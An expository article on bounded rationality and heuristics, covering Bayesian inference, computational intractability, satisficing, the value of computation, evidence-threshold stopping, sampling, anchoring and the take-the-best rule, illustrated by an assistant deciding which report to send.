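# Shortcuts in interpretation and inference: how intelligent systems trade accuracy of understanding against cost

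## Why full analysis is rarely possible

People and AI systems seldom work through everything that could bear on what a message means or what follows from it. They take shortcuts, and may do so even with a simple office request. For example, a manager might write to an assistant, "Send the report to the team." The assistant, whether a person or a piece of software, has to work out which report and which team the manager means. The assistant also has to work out what the manager wants beyond the words, perhaps for everyone to have read the report before a meeting at three, and then attach a file, choose the addresses and press send.

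Interpretation is working out what a message, scene or request means. Inference is using evidence and prior knowledge to draw conclusions that go beyond the given facts. The two overlap, but deciding that "the team" means the warehouse team is interpretation, while concluding that the manager would not want draft figures in the file is inference. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Instruction covers both telling another agent what to do and acting on what one has been told. A shortcut is any procedure that omits part of the full analysis to save time, effort or computation, and a heuristic is a shortcut that an agent uses as a standing rule across many cases. Neither term implies a mistake. An assistant who picks the newest file once, in a hurry, has taken a shortcut, which becomes a heuristic if the assistant always does it.

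### What a full analysis would involve

For inference, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose the assistant finds two reports on file, one about quarterly sales and one about an accident in the warehouse. In past messages "the report" has meant the sales report 70 per cent of the time and the accident report 30 per cent. These are the prior probabilities. This message, however, arrived minutes after a meeting about the accident. The assistant reckons that a request for the accident report would come at such a moment with probability 0.6, and a request for the sales report with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of number:

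P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(e | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the accident report and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the sales report. These add up to 0.25, so the probability that the manager means the accident report is 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72 per cent.

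An agent that holds a belief with 72 per cent confidence must still decide what to do. The classical theory of choice requires it to put a value on every possible outcome of every possible act, weight each value by its probability, and take the act with the largest total. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), listed what the agent needs for this: a definite pay-off for each outcome, a consistent ranking of all the pay-offs, and a description of the outcomes so exact that nothing unforeseen can happen. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity.

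The theory also doesn't account for the resources that thinking uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped build the theory. A person who has to bet money on some remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted to allow for this cost but suspected that any attempt would end in paradox.

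### Why no procedure can do it in general

The first difficulty with Bayes' rule is that its denominator sums over every hypothesis. Two reports gave two hypotheses, but the manager may also mean the draft or the final version, the whole team or only its senior members, an attachment or a link, now or after the meeting. Every two-way ambiguity doubles the number of complete readings, so ten ambiguities give 1,024 readings and thirty give about 1.07 billion. A machine that checked a million readings a second would need about 18 minutes for thirty ambiguities and more than 36,000 years for sixty.

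The explosion occurs because the ambiguities in real messages depend on one another. If the manager means the accident report, for example, "the team" is more likely to be the warehouse team. If the ambiguities were independent, the agent could settle each alone. Usually, though, each depends directly on only a few others, and computer scientists exploit this with a tool called a Bayesian network. Pearl's *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* defines it as a diagram whose nodes stand for propositions or variables and whose arrows mark direct dependencies, with conditional probabilities giving the strength of each. According to Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, its first developers were working on a problem of interpretation: how people combine top-down information about meaning with bottom-up information from perception. For thirty yes-or-no variables, each depending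 directly on at most three others, a network stores at most 240 probabilities (eight apiece), while a full table would need over a billion.

However, a compact description does not guarantee a quick answer. Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so that doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even where they seem hard to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient procedure for it would yield efficient procedures for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) write in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*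 that, if the conjecture is true, computing times for NP-hard problems become astronomically long for all but the smallest inputs. Researchers call such problems intractable. This applies to procedures that must solve every case correctly, and many individual cases may still be easy.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The essential reason, as *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains, is that a network can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its basic statements. The network has a node for each statement, with a fifty-fifty probability of being true, further nodes that compute the parts of the formula, and a final node for the result. The probability that the final node is true exceeds zero exactly when the formula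 can be made true. A method that computed probabilities efficiently in every network could therefore solve every satisfiability problem efficiently, and satisfiability is one of the hardest problems in NP.

Even approximating a probability to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993. Huggins describes the two kinds of guarantee they considered. An absolute approximation must lie within a fixed distance ε of the true probability p, and a relative approximation must lie between p ÷ (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε). If p is 0.72 and ε is 0.05, the absolute guarantee allows anything from 0.67 to 0.77, and the relative one anything from about 0.69 to 0.76. Absolute approximation is hard only when ε is below 0.5, because an answer of 0.5 is never off by more than that. Relative approximation is hard because, in the puzzle network, the estimate would still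 have to distinguish a probability of zero from one slightly above it, which would solve the puzzle. Random sampling procedures that succeed only with high probability face the same difficulty, unless another widely held conjecture about computation is false.

These results concern networks in general, and the exceptions matter for what follows. The puzzle network depends on its later nodes following from the earlier ones with certainty. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that approximation is hard for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They found an efficient sampling procedure with a guaranteed relative accuracy for networks where the chance of each value does not vary too widely with the state of the nodes it depends on. Exact inference also becomes tractable when the connections stay close to the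 shape of a branching tree and each variable has few possible values, as Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

Some cognitive scientists doubt that any of this applies to minds. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have argued that people only behave as if they made the ideal calculations, much as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that "algorithm" covers any finite procedure, including one run by a neural network or some other physical system. Researchers have claimed that soap bubbles and folding proteins solve NP-hard problems efficiently, but those claims failed when examined. Quantum computers are not known to solve such problems efficiently either. The reply seems right to methodologists in both camps, but it rules out only a mind that gets the ideal answer every time, not one that often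 gets it in the cases it usually meets.

### Satisficing

Simon had proposed a way of working within such limits decades before these proofs. In the 1955 paper, he replaced the search for the best option with a search for one that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level. This strategy is known as satisficing. His example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, he must answer each before he sees the next, and he takes the first that is at least that much.

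An obvious objection is that a rational seller should care about the difference between $16,000 and $25,000. Simon answered partly that the seller may never have both offers in front of him. He also worked out the ideal acceptance price. On any given day, it equals the sum the seller can expect if he refuses that day and chooses ideally afterwards. Computing it requires virtually complete information about the offers of all later days, far more than he needs to judge the offer in hand. A seller without that information can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

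The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a search that finds nothing at first need not go on forever. Agents can also respond to failure by considering more options, and Simon took the balance between lowering the aspiration level and widening the search as a measure of persistence. For example, an assistant who cannot find the final version of a report may settle for the draft or look in another folder.

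The method can leave far fewer continuations to examine. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations (a one followed by 24 zeros). He examined fewer than 100 lines in each position by looking for a move that led to a clearly won position and dropping any move to which the opponent had a good answer. With only two positions, this was a demonstration rather than an experiment, and Simon called the estimate rough.

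A lower standard does not always shorten the search. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, consider the task of finding the most probable explanation, the combination of answers that best fits the evidence. This task is NP-hard, and so is finding any explanation whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, whatever threshold between zero and one the agent picks. A satisficer with a fixed threshold can therefore face a search as intractable as the search for the best explanation. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that if P ≠ NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem cannot be wrong in only finitely many cases. If it were, someone could store the right answers to those cases in a table and consult the table before running the heuristic.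 The combined procedure would be efficient and always correct, which would contradict the hardness of the problem.

Simon says that his method simplifies a chess player's search only if enough of the winning positions are recognisable as clearly won, which depends on the game. In 1956 he argued that the environments to which organisms adapt have properties that make choice simpler. He later coined the term bounded rationality for the whole approach and, according to Wikipedia's article *Bounded rationality*, compared the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of the environment with birds. Where insects crowd the plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air.

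The heuristic "take the newest file" works well in an office where people save each report once, but poorly where somebody resaves old reports every week. Similarly, mathematical results show that inference is tractable for restricted kinds of problem, but an agent can't learn from these results which kind it is facing, and the search for a strategy that fits can itself be intractable.

### Good enough for what, and for whom

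The right aspiration level depends on the task and on how much harm a mistake would do, so the assistant's 72 per cent can't be judged good enough or too low without knowing both. If both reports go to the same five colleagues every month, attaching the wrong one only means sending a second email. If the accident report contains an injured worker's medical details and the team includes outside contractors, a 28 per cent chance of having misread the request is far too high, because a second email can't undo the disclosure. Weighing the harm of an error against the effort of further thinking leads to the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of analysis, minus a penalty for the time and effort that step takes.

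The harm may also fall on somebody who had no say in the standard, as when the assistant saves a minute and the injured worker loses their privacy. Simon allowed for this when he extended satisficing to choices with several pay-offs that have no common measure. In a group decision, each member has a pay-off, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets a separate minimum for every member. A gain for one member therefore cannot make up for a loss that takes another below their minimum. Engineers do something similar when they measure a single system in several ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the designer of a machine-learning classifier may maximize accuracy while keeping false alarms and running time within set limits. In both cases, the search procedure cannot set the limits, so somebody has to choose them.

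### Ways of saving effort

The assistant can stop early, by opening the folder and taking the first file that looks right. It can leave information out, by judging from the file name without checking the calendar, or by choosing the report and the team as if the two choices were unrelated. It can reuse an earlier answer and send the report to whoever received the last one. Or it can ask the manager which report to send, leaving someone else to supply the missing part. The manager has already saved effort this way, by writing six words and trusting the assistant to fill in the rest.

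A single hurried reply may combine all of these problems, and the team receives the same wrong file whichever one caused the mistake, but each problem needs a different fix. More time helps an assistant who stopped too soon but does little for one who never looks at the calendar. An assistant using an address list that was correct last month needs to check whether the team has changed since. If only the manager knows the missing fact, the assistant can't find it through further analysis.

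## Deciding when further analysis is worth its cost

An assistant can decide when to stop thinking and send an email by estimating the value of computation, which is how much more thinking is expected to improve the result after accounting for the delay. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) proposed that computers estimate this value when they can't finish a full analysis in time, such as when advising a doctor in intensive care. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory of how programs should control their own computation, which was published in 1991.

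### The value of one more step

The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = 𝔼[U(best action after c)] − U(best action now) − cost(c)

U is an action's expected utility, a measure of how good its outcome is likely to be, and 𝔼 averages over the results the computation might produce.

Suppose an assistant gives one reading of a request a probability of 0.8 and a rival reading 0.2. Acting on the wrong reading loses 10 units. Looking through last week's messages would show which reading is right, but would take effort equivalent to losing 1 unit. Acting at once on the more likely reading loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, so checking first saves 2 − 1 = 1 unit. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once would lose only 0.5 units on average. Checking would then lose 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units more than acting at once, so the assistant should skip it. The break-even point is a 10 per cent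 chance of a mistake.

For the manager's request, the assistant had a 28 per cent chance of being wrong. If a mistake only leads to a second email (a loss of 2), the net value of checking is 0.28 × 2 − 1 = −0.44. If it exposes the worker's medical details (a loss of 1,000), the net value is 0.28 × 1,000 − 1 = 279.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which applies the same criterion to people and language models, notes that it can be right to continue with one problem and stop working on another that is equally hard, depending on how much further work is likely to help.

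Horvitz considered other drawbacks besides time. For example, a program is less useful to a doctor who can't follow its reasoning. He also pointed out that an agent can stop early only if its unfinished work is of some use. Computer scientists had mostly studied how long a procedure takes to finish, as if an incomplete answer were worthless. Horvitz wanted procedures whose answers improve steadily with time, and gave the example of a partly sorted file, which is already somewhat useful.

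### Why a computation has to be able to change the choice

In the classical theory, a computation never has negative expected value if its cost is ignored. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a short proof. The agent can always ignore the result and take the action it would have taken anyway, which leaves its expected loss unchanged. It switches only when the result makes another action look better, so on average it can't do worse.

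The proof concerns averages and assumes an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. A single check can still mislead, and an agent that overrates weak evidence may be worse off for checking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that simple heuristics based on the most important information can outperform complex procedures that use far more data less cleverly.

Further analysis gains nothing if it can't change the choice. Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure of one reading and can ask a colleague whose guesses are right 70 per cent of the time. If the colleague agrees, the assistant's confidence rises to 97.8 per cent, and if not, it falls to 89.1 per cent. The assistant acts on the same reading either way, so asking only takes time. If the assistant were only 60 per cent sure, it should listen to the colleague, because a disagreement would change its choice.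 Following the colleague would raise its chance of being right from 60 to 70 per cent, which is worth 1 unit if a mistake loses 10 units.

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), a paper on programs that choose moves by simulating how a game might continue, notes that computation does not, on average, change the estimated value of any single action, because the prospects of good and bad news about it balance out. Computation can still help because the agent chooses after the news arrives. In the 60 per cent case, the probability of the first reading still averages 60 per cent over the colleague's two possible answers, but the probability of whichever reading looks better afterwards averages 70 per cent.

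A computation also isn't worth more simply because it yields more information. Suppose two identical copies of the accident report sit in different folders. Working out which one the manager opened last could completely resolve a fifty-fifty uncertainty, but the team would receive the same document either way. Tuisov proves that an agent which always picks the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available to it. Information and value do coincide if the agent's task is not to choose a file but to state a probability for each possibility, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

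### Looking more than one step ahead

So far, we have valued each computation as if it were the last. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents Russell and Wefald's full definition, in which a computation's value is the improvement that results if the agent continues in the best way afterwards, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations. The agent stops when no computation has positive value.

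Looking more than one step ahead matters when one result can't change the agent's mind but two could. Suppose an assistant is 80 per cent sure of a reading and can consult cues that are each right 70 per cent of the time. A mistake loses 100 units, and consulting a cue loses 1. One opposing cue would lower the assistant's confidence to 63 per cent, and it would keep its reading. A single cue therefore has a net value of −1, and an assistant that looks only one step ahead would consult none. Two opposing cues would lower its confidence to 42 per cent, and it would switch. If it consults one cue, and a second only when the first disagrees, its chance of being right rises from 80 to 82.6 per cent. That gain is worth 2.6 units and takes 1.38 cues on average, for a net value of about +1.2.

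Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop computing too soon but never computes for too long. Whenever such an agent would continue, the ideal agent would too.

Even so, looking one step ahead can work well in practice. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the assumption fails in general, but still used it in a program that played the board game Othello. Their program comfortably beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but their program examined significantly fewer. People may simplify in a similar way. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people choose each mental step by its immediate benefit and cost. Lieder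 and Griffiths report that this model correctly predicted the less-than-ideal way people searched for information in a simple choice task.

Whitehair and Lesser, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Sophisticated Control in Interpretation Systems* (1993), also apply this kind of reasoning to programs that interpret data, such as speech recognisers. They attach three estimates to every step the program could take next: the quality of the final interpretations the step might lead to, the probability of reaching them, and the computation needed to do so. They warn that accurate estimates may take too much computation, in which case the program has to use rough ones.

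### Choosing a program instead of a computation

For any agent that tries to manage its own thinking, working out the value of a step is itself a computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), observe that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. Deliberating about how long to spend on that search would only add another layer of computation.

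Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what the agent's designer optimises. The designer looks for a program that does at least as well, in the environment the agent faces, as any other program its machine could run. An agent with such a program is bounded-optimal, even if its individual decisions aren't ideal. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, which is impossible in any nontrivial environment because choosing takes time. An agent could instead aim to arrive eventually at the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of that sort may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to pick the right move. Even an agent that used the ideal sequence of computations for each decision would first have to find that sequence.

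Some program always meets this standard if the machine can run only finitely many, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run. The best of them may well use a crude rule that fails in cases where more computation would have helped. Horvitz had used the term in 1987 for the best use of computation, given the problems an agent expects and the resources it has. He cautioned that the idea might not be well defined in every setting, and that confirming a program is optimal while it runs could take long enough to make its answer less valuable.

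Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to human minds, under the name of resource rationality. The best heuristic h* for a person to use in a given situation is

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { 𝔼[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ) | h, s₀, B, E] }

"Argmax" means the h that makes the expression in braces largest. H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain B can carry out, E is the environment, and s₀ is the starting situation, including what the person already believes. The first term is the expected utility u of the resulting judgment or decision. The second is the expected cost of using the heuristic for a time t_h, which depends on the mental resources ρ that the heuristic requires and on λ, the value those resources would have had in another use.

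Suppose taking the newest file is right 80 per cent of the time and requires 0.1 units of effort, while reading both reports is right 98 per cent of the time and requires 2. If a mistake loses 10 units, the average loss, including effort, is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 units for taking the newest file and 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 for reading both, so taking the newest file is slightly better. If a mistake loses 100 units, the averages are 20.1 and 4, and the assistant should read both.

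Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a suitable heuristic for most decisions, so the theory does not assume that anyone solves this equation before acting. A person still has to pick the right heuristic for the occasion. Because nobody knows their environment exactly, Lieder and Griffiths add a weaker version of the formula that averages over the environments compatible with what the person has learned. In 2026 they returned to the theory in a book with Frederick Callaway, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*. According to Ramamoorthy's (2026) review, the book holds that a rational agent uses the best algorithm it can, given the resources that thinking takes.

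If a theory has an adjustable cost term, a researcher who sets the costs after seeing the behaviour can make many mistakes look sensible. Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Rahnev, in *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, likewise separates the method from the claim about people. Comparing people's behaviour with a computed optimum is more informative than showing that a model fits that behaviour. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

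### Stopping when the evidence reaches a threshold

For some decisions, the best stopping rule is simple enough to work out by hand. One example is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. An agent collects evidence piece by piece, tracks how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when this ratio passes a set limit.

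Suppose two readings of a message start out equally likely and each cue points to the right one 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each cue multiplies the odds in favour of the reading it supports by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. A cue for one reading and a cue for the other cancel out, so only the lead matters, and five cues against two are exactly as convincing as three against none. If the agent stops when one reading leads by k cues, its chance of being right is

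P = r^k ÷ (1 + r^k), where r = 0.7 ÷ 0.3

Each cue moves the lead towards the right reading by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is k towards the right reading with probability P and k towards the wrong one otherwise, so the average final lead is k × (2P − 1). Dividing this by the average gain per cue gives the average number of cues, k × (2P − 1) ÷ 0.4. The table shows the results when an error costs 100 and a cue costs 2.

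| Lead needed (k) | Chance of being right | Mean number of cues | Expected cost of errors | Expected cost of cues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 15.5 | 6.9 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 7.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 3.3 | 18.7 | 22.0 |

A lead of three cues gives the best balance between errors and analysis. If an error becomes ten times as serious, the best lead rises only to six, which takes an average of 14.8 cues to reach. The increase is small because each extra cue in the lead more than halves the remaining errors. Much higher stakes can therefore justify only moderately more analysis, provided the quality of the evidence stays the same.

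An agent that looks only one step ahead would do badly here. Once one reading leads by a single cue, the next cue can at most tie the two, so it can't put the other reading ahead. The agent therefore stops at k = 1 and loses 32 units when it could have lost only 20.1.

Waiting for a lead also works better than fixing the number of cues in advance. An agent that always took eleven cues and went with the majority would be right 92.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one that waits for a lead of three and uses 6.4 cues on average. The second agent uses fewer cues because it stops early in easy cases. About 4 per cent of its decisions need more than fifteen cues, but 37 per cent end after only three. Hay and colleagues show that there may be no upper limit on how long an ideal agent computes in a particular case, since the evidence can keep returning to a tie. But they also prove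 that the expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, which in this example is 50 ÷ 2 = 25 cues.

The arithmetic works only if the cues are independent. If three colleagues all heard the same rumour, their agreement counts as one cue, and an agent that treats it as three will stop analysing too soon and be far too confident.

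Psychologists use a continuous version of this procedure, the drift-diffusion model, to explain quick perceptual judgments. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and decides whether more of them are going left or right. The model keeps a running total of the difference between the evidence for the two answers. In each short interval dt, the total changes by v dt + s dW, where v is the average rate at which evidence favours the correct answer and s dW is random noise. The person answers when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. Moving the thresholds further apart makes answers slower and more accurate, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that this procedure reaches any required accuracy as quickly as possible, and worked out which threshold gives the most reward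 per second.

People in these experiments gathered more evidence than the reward-maximising threshold required, Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reported in 2014, although psychologists have often concluded that people decide too quickly. The loss from such caution may be small. Suppose cues like those in the table arrive once a second, each right answer earns a point, and twenty seconds pass between one decision and the next round of cues. Deciding at a lead of two then earns the most points per second. Waiting for a lead of three lowers that rate by less than 3 per cent, while deciding at a lead of one lowers it by more than 7 per cent. Someone unsure of the best threshold would therefore be wise to err on the high side, at least with numbers like these.

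Dot experiments deliver cues at a fixed rate, unlike ordinary thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) uses a chess engine to test the wider theory on a large collection of online games. Players tended to think longer when further thought was more beneficial, and this pattern was linked to expertise. Their thinking times also reflected their uncertainty about the benefit and the cost of using up the clock. Because these were real games, laboratory instructions can't explain the pattern, but data of this kind can't show exactly what calculation produces it.

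### Deciding from a few samples

A person often has no cues to count and has to imagine the outcome instead. Someone deciding whether a colleague will be offended by a message may picture the colleague reading it and go by the reaction that comes to mind. Each simulation works like a random draw from the person's beliefs. A person who thinks offence is 70 per cent likely will picture an offended colleague about 70 per cent of the time, even if they couldn't state that figure.

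If the belief is well founded, so that one answer is right with probability 0.7, choosing by a single sample succeeds 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Going with the majority of three samples picks the likelier answer 78.4 per cent of the time and succeeds 61 per cent of the time. An exact calculation would always pick the likelier answer and succeed 70 per cent of the time. More samples can never do better than this, because they come from what the person already believes and bring no new evidence about the colleague. With outside cues, accuracy can get as close to 100 per cent as the agent likes, if it is willing to spend enough effort gathering them.

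Extra samples bring a modest benefit, and they take time. Suppose acting on a decision takes ten seconds, a sample takes one second, and another decision of the same kind is always waiting. In 1,100 seconds, a person who takes one sample per decision makes 100 decisions and gets 58 right. A person who takes three samples per decision has time for only about 85 decisions and gets 52 right. A person who guesses without sampling makes 110 decisions and gets 55 right.

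Edward Vul and colleagues made a more general calculation of this kind in 2014. As Lieder and Griffiths report it, the best number of samples is usually very small, and a single sample is best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action. This may explain probability matching. When one button pays out 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, people tend to press the better one on about 70 per cent of trials, even though pressing it every time would pay out more often. Deciding by a single sample would produce this pattern, because the sample would favour the better button about 70 per cent of the time.

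The conclusion depends on the penalty for mistakes. If each wrong answer in the example cancelled out a right one, five samples would do slightly better than three, and both would beat one. In Vul's model, too, the best number of samples rises with the stakes. Lieder and Griffiths point to experiments in which people moved from probability matching towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake increased. These results fit the model, but they would also fit almost any theory in which people try harder for more money.

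With so few samples, it matters which outcomes a person imagines. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, derives the best way to estimate the value of an action from a limited number of simulations. The person should imagine an outcome o in proportion to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) its utility and ū the average utility of past events. For example, let ū be zero, and take an action that has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units and otherwise gains 1. The weights are 10 for the disaster and 0.99 for the ordinary outcome, so the person should picture the disaster about 91 per cent of the time and then correct for having done so. With only a few simulations the correction is incomplete, and the person will overestimate how common disasters are. Lieder found that people did overestimate the frequency of events more when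 the events were more extreme. The alternative is to sample outcomes as often as they occur, and somebody who does that with three simulations will overlook the disaster about 97 per cent of the time.

### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Stopping early may also explain anchoring, in which people's estimates of a quantity tend to stay close to whatever number they had in mind just before, even if that number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made the effect famous in 1974, took it as evidence that people rely on fallible heuristics.

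Lieder and colleagues modelled anchoring as a series of adjustments. A person starts from the anchor, considers a small random change, and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how plausible the new value is. In the long run, this procedure produces each estimate with a frequency proportional to its probability given what the person knows, whatever the anchor. In a simulation Lieder describes, the anchor no longer had any influence after 250 adjustments. But each adjustment takes time. The best number of adjustments minimises the combined loss from error and time spent, and it is often so small that much of the bias remains.

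A simplified version without the randomness shows how this happens. Suppose the right answer is 100, a person starts from 60, and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The penalty is 1 for each unit of error and 2 for each adjustment. The first adjustment reduces the error by 8 units, the second by 6.4, and the seventh by 2.1. An eighth would reduce it by only 1.7, which is less than the penalty for adjusting, so the person stops at about 92. Someone who starts from 140 stops at about 108. If the penalty for each adjustment is 4, the person who started from 60 stops after four adjustments, at about 84. If the penalty for error doubles instead, the estimate reaches about 96. To decide when to stop, the person needs to have learned how much another adjustment usually helps, but doesn't need to know the right answer.

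The model therefore predicts that anchoring should get stronger as the penalty for taking time rises and weaker as the penalty for errors rises. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this in two experiments that varied both penalties. The predictions held both for anchors that participants came up with and for anchors that the experimenters supplied. In simulations, the same model also reproduced the known effects of time pressure, alcohol, distraction and prior knowledge on anchoring. The experiments are better evidence than the simulations because the researchers set the penalties themselves instead of inferring them from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

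Other explanations of anchoring don't involve adjustment. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued in the 1990s that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. People who are asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres think of reasons why it might be very long, and those reasons raise their estimates. Other psychologists think that an anchor changes how people use the scale of answers but not their idea of the river, so that 3,000 kilometres sounds short after 5,000. Participants may also take the number as a hint, because they reasonably assume that an experimenter wouldn't mention an irrelevant one.

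The hint explanation does not easily account for anchors that participants produce themselves, since nobody has given them a hint. The effect of costs is harder to interpret. It fits the idea that people stop adjusting when further effort is no longer worthwhile. But people who care more about accuracy might also look harder for facts that contradict the anchor, which would weaken the bias on Strack and Mussweiler's account too. More than one process may well be involved, particularly when the experimenter supplies the anchor.

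Lieder concludes from the experiments that anchoring results from the rational use of finite time. Even if adjustment is the right explanation, the experiments show only that people adjust more when accuracy is rewarded and less when slowness is penalized. People could do that and still stop well before or well after the point that best balances accuracy against time. The model also takes the starting number as given. It can explain why someone who begins from an irrelevant number stops before its influence has worn off, but not why they began there when they could have started from something they knew about the subject.

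## Leaving information out

An agent can also save effort by ignoring evidence it could easily have consulted, as when an assistant chooses a report by its file name without checking the calendar. This may well make its judgment worse, but under some conditions an agent makes fewer mistakes by ignoring part of the evidence than by weighing all of it. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about how often those conditions hold.

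### Take-the-best

Much of the argument concerns a rule called take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the answer may know cues to it, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is the larger one, among pairs where only one city has it. The validity of the football cue is 87 per cent.

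If a person using take-the-best has heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one. If they have heard of neither, they guess. If they have heard of both, they go through the cues from most to least valid, stop at the first one that favours either city, and choose that city. If no cue favours either, they guess. The table shows the cues for Hamburg and Cologne.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
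|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 51% | no | no |

The fifth cue is the first to separate the cities, so the person stops there and correctly chooses Hamburg, which had about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 950,000. The person never reaches the licence-plate cue, which points to Cologne. Someone who counted the features would find five for each city and have to guess. Take-the-best can also give the wrong answer. Between Dortmund and Essen, only Dortmund has a top football team, so the rule picks Dortmund, although Essen was slightly larger.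 Once a cue separates two cities, no combination of lower-ranked cues can change the choice.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that use every cue. Tallying counts the features each city is known to have, and weighted tallying counts each in proportion to its validity. Two linear models also subtract points for features a city lacks, one with equal weights and one with weights based on validity. Multiple regression chooses the weights that best fit the data and allows for overlap between cues. The test covered all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. It was taken by thousands of simulated people who differed in how many cities they recognised and how many facts they knew.

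Take-the-best and weighted tallying each got 65.8 per cent of the pairs right on average, regression 65.7 per cent and plain tallying 65.6 per cent. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 available facts (ten for each city, including whether the person recognised its name). The linear models got only about 62 per cent right, because they sometimes chose an unfamiliar city over a familiar one that lacked many of the features. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models choose the familiar city, the gap disappeared. The order of the cues mattered less than one might expect, since a version of take-the-best that tried them in random order still got 64.7 per cent right.

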